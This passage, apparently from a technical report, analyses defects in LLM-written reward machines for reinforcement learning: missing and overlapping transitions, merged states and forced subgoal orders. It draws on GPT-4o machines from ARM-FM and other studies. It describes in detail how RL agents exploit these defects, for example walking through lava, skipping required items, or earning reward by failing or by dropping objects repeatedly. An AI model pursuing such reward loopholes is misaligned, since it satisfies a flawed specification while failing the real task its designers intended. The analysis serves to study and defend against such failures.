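The second row did not exist before, because no single step could collect both items. Writing out the guards in full requires deciding how to handle such cases.

A program can check a transition table for completeness and determinism without a reference machine. For each state and each set of propositions, it counts the guards that hold and reports any count other than one. This task requires 96 checks.

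### What a program does with a missing entry

When no guard holds, the else rule keeps the machine in its current state. The ARM-FM prompt requires the model to write this rule as a line for every state.

A stricter program stops with an error when a transition is missing. This can end a training run, but the error message includes the state and the event. The error appears only when the agent reaches the gap, so a missing entry for lava in uWI stays hidden until the agent has collected both items and then stepped on lava, which may be late in training.

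The last option is to reject, so that any input the author left out counts as a failure. *Simulation Algorithms for Symbolic Automata (Technical Report)* (2018) gives the standard construction, which adds a non-accepting sink state and a transition to it from every other state. The automaton takes this transition when none of the state's existing guards hold.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) uses a narrower convention, in which only the empty set of propositions leaves the state unchanged by default. The table needs no entry for a step where no proposition is true, such as walking over bare floor, but it needs one for every nonempty set.

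Which treatment the program uses can matter as much as what the model left out. Take two omissions from the 30-entry table.

The first missing entry is for lava in uWI, when the agent holds both items. Suppose Layout 1 has lava on cell 9, between the wood and the workbench, and a side path around it that takes two extra steps. The reference machine rejects the direct route, so the best behaviour is to take the side path, which earns 0.9¹² = 0.282. Without the lava entry, the else rule treats lava as ordinary floor, so the direct route earns 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 and an agent under machine-only reward learns to walk through the lava. If missing entries mean rejection, the machine correctly fails the agent for stepping on lava, and the omission does no harm.

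The second case is the workbench in uI, when the agent holds only the iron. Under the else rule the machine stays in uI, which is correct. Under rejection, the machine fails an agent for walking past the workbench too early. In Layout 2 the iron is at cell 2, the workbench at cell 4 and the wood at cell 8, so every agent must pass the workbench to reach the wood. The machine fails the agent when it gets to the workbench, at step 4 at the earliest, so no behaviour earns any reward.

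| Missing entry | Else rule | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| lava in uWI (Layout 1 with lava) | walks through lava, 0.349 | takes the side path, 0.282 |
| bench in uI (Layout 2) | solves the task, 0.282 | cannot succeed, 0 |

The first case does less harm when the machine's reward is added to the environment's. Suppose the environment gives its own reward of 1 only for a clean success. The side path then has a return of 2 × 0.282 = 0.565, against 0.349 for the lava, so the agent goes around. But if the side path takes eight extra steps instead of two, its return is 2 × 0.9¹⁸ = 0.300, and the agent crosses the lava again. When the machine serves only as a hint, the second case is the main concern because it is under-acceptance.

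The four states in which the task is still running have 20 entries in total. In 11 of them the correct move is to stay, in five it is to advance, and in four it is to reject because of lava. If one entry is missing, the else rule therefore gives the correct move in 11 of the 20 cases, while rejection does so in only four. But the else rule gets all four lava entries wrong, and each of those omissions lets a violation go unpenalized. Rejection instead fails runs that should continue, and its mistakes are easier to notice because the agent keeps failing.

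The else rule also makes the completeness check useless, because a table with an else line in every state is complete no matter which transitions the model omitted. A machine without the lava line therefore passes the coverage item on the ARM-FM critic's checklist. The prompt also tells the critic to look for missing edge cases, but the critic will catch this one only if it considers lava.

In the Craftium machine published by Creus Castanver and colleagues, the last transition, for mining the diamond, leads to a state u4 that is absent from the list of states and has no transitions, not even an else line. A program that stops on missing entries would reject this machine or crash when the agent mined the diamond, while one that stays in its current state would run it without an error.

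A program can reward failure if it uses a single end state for success and failure and attaches the reward to the pair of states a transition connects. Finishing at the workbench moves the machine from uWI to the end state and gives a reward of 1. If missing entries lead to the same end state, stepping on lava in uWI causes the same transition and also gives a reward of 1. In the lava corridor, this happens at step 9 and has a value of 0.387, more than the agent can get by finishing the task. Separate accepting and rejecting states prevent this error.

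### When two guards hold at once

No agreed convention determines which transition to take when several conflict. Many programs take the first one in the file that applies, so the order of the lines affects how the machine behaves. The reference text lists the lava transition last in every state. Of the 20 conflicts on the full table, 18 involve lava, and under this rule the lava transition is not taken in any of them. For example, an agent carrying both items that steps onto a workbench in lava reaches uA and earns 1. Moving the lava lines to the top would reverse all 18 outcomes without changing any guard. Listing dangerous events first works only if the model that writes the machine and the program that runs it both follow that rule.

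A program that keeps its transitions in an unordered collection may check them in a different order on each run, so when more than one matches, the next state and the reward depend on chance. Toro Icarte and colleagues' argument for learning over pairs of environment state and machine state requires δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) to give a single next machine state. If a conflict is unresolved, the same action from the same pair can lead to different machine states and rewards, and the agent observes nothing that explains the difference.

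Randomness in the table isn't a defect in itself. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* covers probabilistic reward machines, whose transition function gives a probability for each next state. The designer chooses these probabilities, but when transitions conflict, the probabilities depend on how the code happens to resolve the conflict and may change when someone edits the file.

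The remedy for overlapping guards is to add negations. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give the example of a crafting task in which the agent can start on either of two branches. One guard requires the first item of one branch and the absence of the first item of the other. Without the negation, a step on which both items are present would satisfy both guards. The office machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues also uses a negation, giving a reward for reaching the office only if the agent isn't on a decoration.

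Some conflicts between transitions never occur in the environment. In the published DoorKey machine, state u1 has one transition for an open door and another for no longer holding the key. The two conditions are logically compatible, but they never hold together in u1, because the agent must hold the key to unlock the door and the machine leaves u1 for good once the door is open.

### The first state of the Meta-World machine

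The machine for the Meta-World robot-arm tasks has a conflict that the arm can run into. Its first state, u0, has these lines:

```
(u0, near_object) -> u1
(u0, grasp_success) -> u2
(u0, else) -> u0
```

The first transition gives a reward of 0.20 and the second 0.40. From u1, a successful grasp leads to u2 and gives another 0.40. A gripper can't hold an object without being near it, so `near_object` should be true whenever `grasp_success` is true. Suppose the machine is in u0, and the arm has just grasped the object and keeps holding it.

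| Step | `near_object` checked first | `grasp_success` checked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u0 → u1, 0.20 | u0 → u2, 0.40 |
| 2 | u1 → u2, 0.40 | stays in u2, 0 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The reward for the same grasp is 0.60 or 0.40, depending on which line the program reads first. If the choice is random with equal odds, the reward averages 0.50.

On an ordinary approach the order doesn't matter, because the gripper comes near the object some steps before it closes. `near_object` fires alone, and the grasp then brings the total to 0.60. The conflict arises only if both facts become true while the machine is in u0. This is most likely just after a drop, which sends the machine from u2 back to u0 with the gripper still close to the object. (The arm can also gain reward by dropping the object repeatedly, which is a separate defect.)

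State u2 has larger conflicts. An object that has reached its target should also count as near it. If both conditions become true in the same step, the machine either gives a reward of 1.50 at once or, following the printed order of the lines, gives 0.80 and then another 1.50. If the arm lets go in the step that brings the object near the target, the printed order sends the machine back to u0 with a penalty of 0.40, although the next line would have given a reward of 0.80.

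In Creus Castanver and colleagues' formal definition, the labelling function returns a single event at each step, so two events can't happen together. In the generated code, however, several event functions can return true at the same step. Their training algorithm takes one event per step and doesn't specify which one to use when there are several. The critic's checklist covers whether the events account for every case, but not whether two can happen together. The person who rescaled this machine's rewards did not change the events.

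The text format makes the problem hard to see because its guards are only names. If they were logical formulas, a program could test each pair for overlap, but it can't infer from the names that grasping an object implies being near it. It would have to run the labelling functions on recorded states and look for steps where two of them return true. The format also has no "and" or "not", but a model can put them inside an event's name, as the KeyCorridor machine does with `on_purple_door_and_not_has_key`. An event called `near_object_and_not_grasped` would have removed the conflict in u0.

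### How often GPT-4o leaves gaps and conflicts

Nguena Timo and colleagues counted these faults in tables written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One program generated random reference machines with five inputs and two outputs, 30 for each number of states, and another described each machine in English, with one sentence per transition. GPT-4o had to turn the description into a table with columns for state, input, output and next state. A correct table has 25 rows for a five-state machine and 50 for a ten-state machine. The prompt ended with a reminder that the machine should be complete and deterministic.

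They sorted the differences from the reference into four types. The last column multiplies the mean for ten states by the 30 machines.

| Fault | Mean per machine, 5 states | Mean per machine, 10 states | Approximate total, 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional transition, mainly nondeterminism | 0 | 0.07 | 2 |
| Missing transition | 0.03 | 0.43 | 13 |
| Wrong output | 0 | 0.27 | 8 |
| Wrong next state | 0 | 0.33 | 10 |
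| All | 0.03 | 1.1 | 33 |

Even with the reminder in the prompt, about 15 of the 33 faults made the transition table incomplete or nondeterministic, and nearly all of these were missing transitions. A simple check of the table would have caught them. It would have missed the other 18 or so, since a table with a wrong reward or next state can still be complete and deterministic.

Doubling the number of states to ten raised the fault rate from about one row in 750 to one in 45. The faults also cluster. If each of the 50 rows went wrong independently at that rate, about two thirds of the ten-state machines would contain a fault, but only 9 of the 30 did. One machine had 11 faults, a third of the total. GPT-4o seems to copy most descriptions perfectly but lose track of its position in a few, making many errors.

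Nguena Timo and colleagues ran four experiments, each to test a different repair method, and the number of faulty machines varied a good deal between them.

| Method of repair | Faulty, 5 states | Repaired | Faulty, 10 states | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of wrong transitions | 2 of 30 | 2 | 9 of 30 | 9 |
| Distinguishing sequences | 1 of 30 | 1 | 7 of 30 | 0 |
| Checking sequence | 5 of 30 | 2 | not tested | – |
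| Search without the language model | 15 of 30 | 15 | 26 of 30 | 26 |

In the last experiment, Nguena Timo and colleagues reworded the prompt to show that their approach doesn't depend on it, and half of the small machines and 87% of the larger ones were faulty. The repairs still worked, but the jump in faults suggests that the quality of the first draft depends heavily on the prompt, so none of these percentages is a stable property of GPT-4o.

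### Which repairs worked

GPT-4o corrected every machine when told exactly which transitions to add, remove and keep. Most machines took one attempt, and none took more than three. This feedback requires the reference machine, so the experiment tests whether the model can follow corrections and is not a practical repair method.

The distinguishing sequences gave the model less information. The prompt contained the correct outputs for an input sequence that the draft handled incorrectly, but GPT-4o had to work out which row was wrong. This fixed the only faulty five-state machine but none of the seven ten-state machines, although the procedure allowed up to 50 attempts for each. Shelat and colleagues' hints had a similar weakness, since strings that an automaton got wrong often weren't enough to fix the automata for harder problems.

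A checking sequence is a single long input sequence with its outputs, chosen so that no different machine of the same size could produce the same outputs. An expert only has to supply the correct outputs for that one sequence. In this test, the reference machine supplied them instead, and two of five machines were corrected. Computing the sequences took so long that the researchers didn't try machines with ten states.

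The remaining method uses the language model only for the first draft. It assumes that GPT-4o makes certain kinds of errors and adds every transition that could correct them, which produces a large family of candidate machines. A logic solver then finds input sequences for which the candidates give different outputs. An expert supplies the correct outputs, and the method discards the candidates that don't match. It finds the correct machine whenever that machine is among the candidates.

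The method's success depended heavily on that condition. The researchers assumed wrong outputs and missing transitions, which they describe as the most frequent faults, but in their counts wrong next states outnumber wrong outputs. For 12 of the 26 faulty ten-state machines, they had to add transitions from the reference so that the right answer was among the candidates. This would be impossible without a reference, so the 100% success rate overstates what the method could do in practice. The method also needed up to 89 questions for a machine with 50 rows. A person who knew the states could have filled in the table by hand with fewer answers, though questions about behaviour are easier for someone who doesn't know the states.

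For gaps and conflicts, a checker can give feedback close to the kind that worked, without a reference machine. It can report that state uWI has no transition for lava, or that two guards in u0 can be true at the same time. The model would still have to choose the right next state from the task description. Nguena Timo and colleagues didn't test this kind of feedback.

Newer models write better tables but still produce some malformed ones. All six failures in Parac and Ardon's 120 runs with Gemma-4-31B were malformed machines. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini-Pro 3.1, on software for embedded devices, with 80 samples on state machines. The models did reasonably well at turning a description into a state diagram and clearly worse at turning the diagram into working code. This second step also matters for reward machines, because the code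 determines what happens when the table has no matching entry or has two.

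## Missing states and merged states

A transition table can be complete and deterministic and still be wrong because the machine has too few states. The state is the machine's only memory, so if two histories lead to the same state, the machine treats them alike from then on. A missing state and a merged state are the same defect, because a complete table sends the histories that belonged in the missing state to another one. The iron-only machine described earlier has four states instead of six. It merges "nothing collected" with "wood only", and "iron only" with "wood and iron".

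### When two histories need separate states

A history is the part of a trace up to the present step. Two histories need separate states if some continuation leads to success after one but not after the other. Otherwise, they can share a state. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest correct automaton has exactly one state for each group of histories with the same successful continuations.

In the wood-and-iron task, compare the history "wood" with the history "iron", and continue both with "iron, workbench". The first becomes "wood, iron, workbench", which succeeds. The second becomes "iron, iron, workbench", which doesn't, because the agent never fetched wood. The two histories therefore need separate states. One separating continuation exists for every pair of the four states in which the task is still running:

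| Pair of states | Continuation that separates them | Succeeds from |
|---|---|---|
| u0 and uW | iron, workbench | uW |
| u0 and uI | wood, workbench | uI |
| u0 and uWI | workbench | uWI |
| uW and uI | iron, workbench | uW |
| uW and uWI | workbench | uWI |
| uI and uWI | workbench | uWI |

The accepting state differs from the other five because the agent has already succeeded there. No continuation succeeds from the rejecting state, while "wood, iron, workbench" succeeds from all four running states. So the task needs six states, and every five-state machine gets some trace wrong. But the same continuations succeed after "wood, iron" and "iron, wood", so these two histories can share the state uWI.

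Only continuations that can happen in the environment matter. If each map had one piece of wood and one piece of iron, and each vanished when the agent collected it, "iron, iron" could never occur, and a machine that merged uW with uI would make no mistakes. In DoorKey, the goal lies behind a locked door, so an agent that stands on the goal must have had the key and opened the door. A machine with two states and the single event "at goal" would therefore accept exactly the right traces. The published machine has four states, and the other two exist only to give reward for the key and the door. If the machine must give particular rewards along the way, two histories also need separate states if some continuation earns different rewards after them.

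### Wood and iron merged into "has one item"

In the reference machine, uW and uI look almost alike. Each has one transition forward, one to the rejecting state and an else line. A model that merges them might write the following machine, in which u1 means "has one item" and u2 means "has both". The lava and else lines are unchanged.

```
(u0, wood) -> u1
(u0, iron) -> u1
(u1, wood) -> u2
(u1, iron) -> u2
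(u2, bench) -> uA
```

The table is complete, and it is deterministic on maps where each cell holds at most one thing. But the machine counts the steps the agent spends on items without recording which items. The proposition iron is true at every step the agent spends on the iron, so two steps there take the machine from u0 to u2.

Suppose the agent can also wait for a step. In Layout 2, with iron at cell 2, the workbench at cell 4 and wood at cell 8, it can walk to the iron, wait one step and go on to the workbench.

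| Layout | Walk | Steps | Value, merged machine | Value, reference machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | straight to the workbench, past both items | 10 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| 1 | the same, with one step's wait on the iron | 11 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| 2 | wait on the iron, then the workbench | 5 | 0.590 | 0 |
| 2 | iron, wood, back to the workbench | 12 | 0.282 | 0.282 |

An agent trained with machine-only reward learns to skip the wood in Layout 2. If it cannot stand still, it can step off the iron and back on, for a total of six steps and a return of 0.531, which is still higher than the return from collecting the wood.

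In Layout 1 the agent has to pass the wood on its way to the workbench, and waiting on the iron only delays the reward, so its best behaviour is the correct one. A developer who trained and tested only in Layout 1 would measure a 100% success rate and find nothing wrong with the machine.

Ordinary test traces can miss the defect too. A natural way to write failing traces is to delete one event at a time from the successful trace "wood, iron, workbench". The merged machine correctly rejects all three results, because it still requires two item events before the workbench. It wrongly accepts only traces that repeat an item, such as "iron, iron, workbench".

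Adding the environment's own reward of 1 for real success may not be enough to make the correct walk worth more than the shortcut. In Layout 2, the correct walk is then worth 2 × 0.282 = 0.565, still below the shortcut's 0.590. With γ = 0.99, the correct walk is worth more, at 1.773 against 0.951.

If the episode continued after the shortcut, the agent could in principle also do the real task. It would have to cross cell 5 to the right on its way to the wood and to the left on its way back, with the machine in uA both times. A policy that depends only on the cell and the machine state must treat both crossings the same way, so the agent would need its own memory to make up for the missing state.

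Agents can learn such a memory from reward, but not reliably. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents to steer finite automata whose state they couldn't see, with a reward only at the end. In tasks that required a running count modulo k, an agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, learned most of the hidden state for k = 2 and 3. At k = 11, it learned about a third as much as an agent that had also been trained on the true state. An agent trained with a weaker algorithm did no better than random play on the simplest counting task, even with five times the training. These automata were correct but hidden from the agent, whereas a merged machine is visible but wrong. In both cases, the agent has to work out a distinction it isn't given.

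As a hint, the merged machine does little damage, because it accepts every successful trace.

The number of states saved by merging grows quickly with the number of items. For n items in any order, a correct machine needs 2ⁿ states to track progress, while a machine that only counts items needs n + 1. With six items, that is 64 states against 7, and writing out 64 by hand is tedious. Parac and Ardon's method of joining small machines removes this reason to merge states.

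### Merged is not the same as coarse

A machine is coarse if it accepts the right traces but gives reward for few intermediate steps. The reference machine for the wood-and-iron task is coarse because it has all six states but gives only one reward, at the workbench. Coarseness slows learning but does not change what the agent should learn.

In Layout 1, an agent that moves left or right with equal chance, except that it always steps right from cell 0, takes n² steps on average to first reach cell n. The reference machine gives its first reward at cell 10, so the average delay is 100 steps. A machine that also gave 0.2 for the first item would give its first reward at cell 2, after 4 steps on average.

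In the ARM-FM experiments, GPT-4o wrote a machine for KeyCorridor, a grid world in which the agent searches side rooms for a key and then opens a locked door. Creus Castanver and colleagues judged this first machine too sparse. A human reviewer advised the model to define intermediate rewards, such as for crossing doors or entering new rooms. GPT-4o then wrote a denser machine, and the agent trained with it solved the task.

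The denser machine has a merged state, which the reviewer did not correct.

### The KeyCorridor machine ends in the doorway

The printed machine has five states. Its events are standing on the purple door without the key, holding the key, standing on the purple door with the key, and `opened_red_door`, which leads to the final state u4. The code for `opened_red_door` returns true when the agent stands on the red door's cell and the door is open, so the machine finishes when the agent reaches the doorway of the locked room.

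The agent still has to pick up an object behind the locked door, according to Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, the environment's official documentation. The episode ends when it does so or runs out of time. The printed machine has no event for the object and uses u4 for both "standing in the doorway" and "holding the object". By the criterion, these need separate states because only the second is a success.

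The generated labelling code also contains a function called `reached_goal`, which checks whether the agent stands on a goal tile. No transition in the machine uses it, and the critic's instructions forbid unused functions, so it should have failed the review. A transition that required `reached_goal` would never fire. The code for KeyCorridor in Facebook's *modeling long term future* repository, which includes an older copy of BabyAI (a set of grid-world levels with written instructions), places a locked door, a key and a ball, but no goal tile.

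A correct machine for this task needs only two states and one event, "the agent holds the ball", because the agent can't reach the ball without opening the door. The printed machine has more than twice as many states and gives reward four times along the way, but it accepts the wrong traces. The number of states therefore doesn't show whether a machine merges histories it should keep separate, so one has to check which histories share a state.

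### UnlockToUnlock puts the room and the ball in one state

UnlockToUnlock is a BabyAI level with three rooms in a row. In Facebook's copy of the code, the agent starts in the middle room with the key to the right-hand door. The right-hand room contains the key to the left-hand door, and the ball is in the left-hand room. The instruction is to pick up the ball.

The machine that GPT-4o wrote follows this sequence correctly up to the opening of the last door, which takes it to state u4. Then it has these lines:

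```
(u4, entered_goal_room) -> u5
(u4, got_ball) -> u5
(u5, else) -> u5
```

The first transition gives a reward of 0.3 and the second gives 1. Both lead to u5, which the machine never leaves. The agent normally has to enter the room before it can pick up the ball, so the machine gives 0.3 at the entrance and is already in u5 when the agent gets the ball, which means the agent doesn't receive the reward of 1.

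The agent can still claim it on a few maps. The function `entered_goal_room` returns true when the agent's column number is below 5. The door is in column 5 and the room's free cells are in columns 1 to 4, so the function returns false while the agent is in the doorway. If the ball lies in the cell directly behind the door, the agent can put down its key, stand in the doorway and pick up the ball from there. The room has 4 × 4 = 16 free cells, so this works on about one map in 16. On the others, the agent's first step into the room triggers the wrong transition.

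The model evidently knew that the ball mattered, since it wrote an event for it and gave it the largest reward in the machine. It left out the state in which the agent is in the room without the ball. One more state repairs the machine:

```
(u4, entered_goal_room) -> u5
(u5, got_ball) -> u6
```

The rewards stay at 0.3 and 1. The machine then needs to keep a `got_ball` transition from u4 to u6 only for the rare maps where the ball is behind the door.

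### Why the agents succeeded anyway

In the ARM-FM experiments, agents trained with these two machines reached near-perfect reward on both tasks. This was possible because Creus Castanver and colleagues add the machine's reward to the environment's own, and the environment detects success without the machine. Every BabyAI level has a verifier that checks whether the agent has carried out the instruction, according to the Farama Foundation's *BabyAI Environments*. For KeyCorridor, the environment's reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit).

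Their training algorithm also does not end the episode when the machine reaches a final state. The agent stays in u4 or u5 and keeps acting until the environment ends the episode, so it must still learn how to earn the environment's reward there, as in any other state.

The table compares an agent that stops where the machine ends with one that goes on to the ball. It ignores discounting and uses the step limits in the BabyAI code, which are 270 for the smallest KeyCorridor rooms and 1,080 for UnlockToUnlock. It assumes that the agent finishes in 60 steps in KeyCorridor and 120 in UnlockToUnlock, which makes the environment's reward 0.8 and 0.9.

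| Machine | Reward the agent receives | Stops where the machine ends | Picks up the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeyCorridor | machine only | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| KeyCorridor | machine and environment | 1.05 | 1.85 |
| UnlockToUnlock (15 maps in 16) | machine only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| UnlockToUnlock (15 maps in 16) | machine and environment | 0.90 | 1.80 |

If reward came only from the machine, the agent would get none for picking up the ball. It would learn to reach the doorway in one task and the first column of the room in the other, and after that its behaviour would be arbitrary. If the accepting state also ended the episode, as in Parac and Ardon's system, the KeyCorridor agent could never pick up the ball, and the machine would still count every episode as a success.

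The environment's reward easily makes up for the gap because few actions remain. The KeyCorridor version in the experiments has the smallest rooms, three cells across including the walls. Each room has a single free cell, so an agent in the doorway is already next to the ball. It has to put down the key, because a pickup counts only if the agent's hands were empty, and then pick up the ball. An exploring agent can find these actions by chance. If the machine had ended two locked doors earlier, the agent would have faced the kind of long, unrewarded search at which every baseline failed in the same experiments.

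One of the paper's plots fits this account. It shows the machine's reward and the real success rate on UnlockToUnlock during training. The machine's reward climbs first, and the success rate rises sharply only after the agent has learned to complete the machine's whole sequence. The paper presents this as evidence that the intermediate rewards lead the agent towards the goal, which is probably right. But if the machine's sequence had ended with the ball, completing it would have meant succeeding, so the success rate could not have lagged behind.

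The guarantee from Creus Castanver and colleagues also does not cover these machines, because their proposition requires the final reward to exceed everything the agent could collect before it. In KeyCorridor, the final reward is 0.5 and the earlier rewards add up to 0.55. In UnlockToUnlock, entering the room gives 0.3 after earlier rewards of 0.6. This alone does no harm, because the agent collects the earlier rewards on its way to the final one. The more serious failure is that the proof assumes the accepting state is the real goal, and in these machines it is not.

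### Lost branches and needless states in embedded software

The two machines don't show how common the defect is. RealEmbedBench, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, gives some idea, although its state machines control devices and have no rewards. Its 80 samples come from open-source projects and average about 8 states and 14 transitions. When five large general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, drew diagrams from written requirements, the diagrams contained 72% to 76% of the reference states and 56% to 69% of the reference transitions. For an average machine, roughly two states and four to six transitions would be missing.

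These figures are probably higher than the number of real omissions, since a state that the model split or renamed may count as missing. The comparison between models may also favour DeepSeek-v3.2, which had the highest state coverage, because people made the reference diagrams and requirements by correcting its first drafts.

Huang and colleagues then examined 50 incorrect answers. In 11 of them (22%), the model had simplified the transition logic, and in 7 (14%) it had made the state structure more complicated than the reference, but these counts are too small for the difference to mean much. The other common errors were calls to functions that the project doesn't have (38%) and conditions checked at the wrong point (32%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers had more than one error.

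Losing a guard can merge histories even when no state is missing. In one example of simplification, a component preloads data and then synchronises it. It should enter one state if the preload succeeds and another if it fails, with a retry after a timeout. The model kept the four main states, including one for the preload error, but did not give success, failure and retry their own guarded transitions. If nothing checks whether the preload succeeded, the histories "preload succeeded" and "preload failed" merge because they lead to the same next state.

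The misplaced condition in this example would matter more in a reward machine than in a device. When a connection timer expires, the device should do a factory reset if this was its first connection, and otherwise log a warning. The model's code moved to the disconnected state first and checked for a first connection afterwards. A device can do this because its code stores the answer in a variable, but a reward machine has no variables. If a fact holds only at the moment of a transition, the machine must either branch at that moment or use an extra state to remember the fact.

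The opposite error, adding unnecessary states, is much less harmful. In the benchmark's example, the reference has a flat row of states, and the model grouped several of them into larger states with new substates inside. In the wood-and-iron task, the equivalent would be to split uWI into "wood, then iron" and "iron, then wood". The resulting seven-state machine accepts the same traces and gives the same rewards as the original, but the agent has more to learn because it learns a value for each pair of cell and machine state. In an eleven-cell corridor, the extra state adds eleven pairs, and what the agent learns in one copy of the state doesn't carry over to the other. Toro Icarte and colleagues' replay method reduces this extra learning.

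A split also gives the model more lines to write and more chances to leave one out. If the model forgets the lava line in only one of the two copies, the machine treats lava as fatal or harmless depending on the order in which the agent collected the items.

### Whether asking for few states causes merging

ARM-FM prompts both the generator and the critic to keep the number of states as small as possible, which may encourage merging. A model can easily count a machine's states, but to recognize that uW and uI must stay distinct, it has to find a continuation, such as "iron, workbench", that distinguishes them. Shelat and colleagues found models making faulty automata worse by merging states that should have stayed separate.

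Read literally, though, the prompt's demand for the fewest possible states is harmless, because the wood-and-iron task can't be done with fewer than six. GPT-4o also doesn't seem to have been under strong pressure to shrink the published machines. DoorKey and KeyCorridor each need only two states to accept the right traces, but it wrote four for DoorKey and five for KeyCorridor. The prompt also requires dense reward, which pushes towards more states.

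The missing states in these machines have other possible causes. In KeyCorridor, the reviewer had just suggested crossing doors as a sign of progress, and the revised machine ends with a door crossing. Creus Castanver and colleagues don't print the first draft, so it is unclear whether it included the ball. They also report using the same prompt structure for all tasks, changing only the mission and the programming interface details. The DoorKey prompt includes a statement that the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal square. If that statement stayed in the KeyCorridor prompt, it would explain why the model wrote a function for a goal tile that doesn't exist.

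No experiment in either study isolates the effect of asking for few states. Creus Castanver and colleagues kept that request in every run, and Huang and colleagues used a single prompt template for each task, so the claim that compactness prompts cause merging is a plausible guess. Running the ARM-FM set-up on the same tasks with and without the compactness demand would test it. The XLand-MiniGrid tasks would suit this well, because their goals and rules come in a formal language from which a program could build reference machines. The program could then run each generated machine alongside its reference and count the states that merge histories the reference keeps apart.

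## Subgoals forced into a single order

The wood-and-iron task lets the agent collect the items in either order. Deleting the line `(u0, iron) -> uI` from the reference machine forces the order wood, iron, workbench. If the agent collects iron first, the else rule now keeps the machine in u0, so iron counts only after wood. The machine's table is still complete and deterministic, and every trace it accepts is a real success.

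A machine over-sequences when the task allows its subgoals in several orders but the machine accepts only some of those orders. This is a form of under-acceptance in which the machine fails to accept traces that contain all the right events.

### Orders that belong in the machine

Some ordering constraints are part of the task. The agent must have both items before it uses the workbench, and an automaton without that rule would accept runs that don't complete the task.

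Other orders are physically necessary. A locked drawer has to be unlocked before it opens, so a machine that waits for "unlocked" and then for "open" doesn't rule out any possible way of opening it. The chain in the published DoorKey machine is correct for the same reason. Parac and Ardon add such steps on purpose to protect against wrong labels. If the vision-language model mistakenly reports an open drawer while the machine is still waiting for the drawer to be unlocked, the machine does not jump to its accepting state.

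Even a physically necessary order can cause trouble if the agent doesn't have to perform the first step. If the drawer is already unlocked when the episode starts, a machine that requires the proposition "the agent has just unlocked the drawer" stays in its current state, waiting for an event that is no longer necessary. Using the proposition "the drawer is unlocked" instead lets the machine move on at once.

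The wording of a task may also leave the order unclear. One of Parac and Ardon's commands is to close the open drawer and window, then re-engage both locks. This could mean that the agent must close both before locking either, or only that it must close each one before locking it. The second reading allows more orders, so if it is the intended one, a machine built on the first would impose an order the task doesn't require.

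Experts can make the opposite mistake and leave an order too loose. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, by Li, Klassen and colleagues, describes an agent that moves around a grid containing a circle and a triangle in each of three colours. One task is to visit all six objects, with both red ones before any blue one and both blue ones before any green one. Of the 6! = 720 possible orders, 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 are valid, since only the two objects of each colour can swap. The paper also writes the task as a temporal logic formula for a comparison method that takes such formulas as input. The formula requires only that at least one red object comes before the first blue one, and at least one blue object before the first green one, which allows 120 orders. The main method used a machine with the correct rule, so the mistake affected only the comparison.

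### How fast the table grows

A chain that fixes the order of the subgoals is much shorter than the full machine it replaces, which needs 2ⁿ states for n subgoals and, in each state, a transition for each subgoal still open.

| Subgoals | Valid orders | States, any order | Transitions, any order | States, chain | Transitions, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
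| 6 | 720 | 64 | 192 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 256 | 1,024 | 9 | 8 |

The chain accepts only one of the orders in the second column. Writing the full machine by hand is "tedious and error-prone", according to Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*. In one of their test tasks, an agent collects boxes from a grid and brings them to a station one at a time. They generated the machines automatically, with separate branches for different orders, but those for more than five boxes did not fit in memory.

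The colour rule keeps the six-object task much smaller. Li and colleagues' machine for it has 10 states and 18 transitions. Each of the three colours needs four transitions because the agent can visit its circle and triangle in either order. The remaining six transitions end the episode when the agent visits a later colour too early.

Li and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to write this machine from a description that stated the full rule, including that circles and triangles of the same colour could come in either order. GPT-4o failed all five attempts, getting one transition wrong each time. The reasoning model o3, from 2025, succeeded in all five. They don't report which transitions GPT-4o got wrong, so these may not have been ordering errors. But leaving out any one of the 12 transitions that record progress would cause an ordering error, because each lies on half of the eight valid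 orders and the machine would accept only the other four.

An automatic reviewer could easily miss this error. The critic's checklist in ARM-FM covers whether the order of the states enforces the logic of the mission, which a chain does, but not whether the machine also accepts other valid orders. A test on one successful trace also misses the error if the trace happens to follow the chain. Swapping two subgoals that can be done in either order and running the machine again would expose it.

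### What the wood-first chain costs

In Layout 1, with iron at cell 2, wood at cell 8 and the workbench at cell 10, an agent using the reference machine walks straight to the workbench in 10 steps. With the wood-first chain, it walks over the iron with no effect, reaches the wood at step 8, returns to the iron at step 14 and arrives at the workbench at step 22. The discounted reward is 0.9²² = 0.098 instead of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349.

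The agent still solves the task every time. The only sign of the defect is that, after collecting everything, it goes back to fetch the iron a second time.

An iron-first chain would do no harm in either corridor, since the agent passes the iron first in both. Over-sequencing hurts only on maps where the machine's order isn't the best one. A chain may therefore pass every test on the training maps but fail on a new map where the items are in the opposite order.

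The agent may still learn the detour when the environment gives its own reward. Suppose the environment adds a reward of 1 for real success and then ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the straight walk earns 0.349 from the environment and nothing from the machine. The detour earns both rewards, but they total only 2 × 0.098 = 0.197, so the agent walks straight. With γ = 0.99, the straight walk earns 0.904 and the detour 1.603, so the agent learns the detour.

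Used as a hint, the chain would last only until the agent succeeded by the direct route.

### Lasting and momentary propositions

The effect of the detour depends on whether the proposition iron stays true or holds only for a moment. So far it has been true whenever the agent stands on the iron's cell. It could instead mean "the agent is carrying iron" or "the agent has just picked up the iron". The last of these never becomes true again if the iron vanishes.

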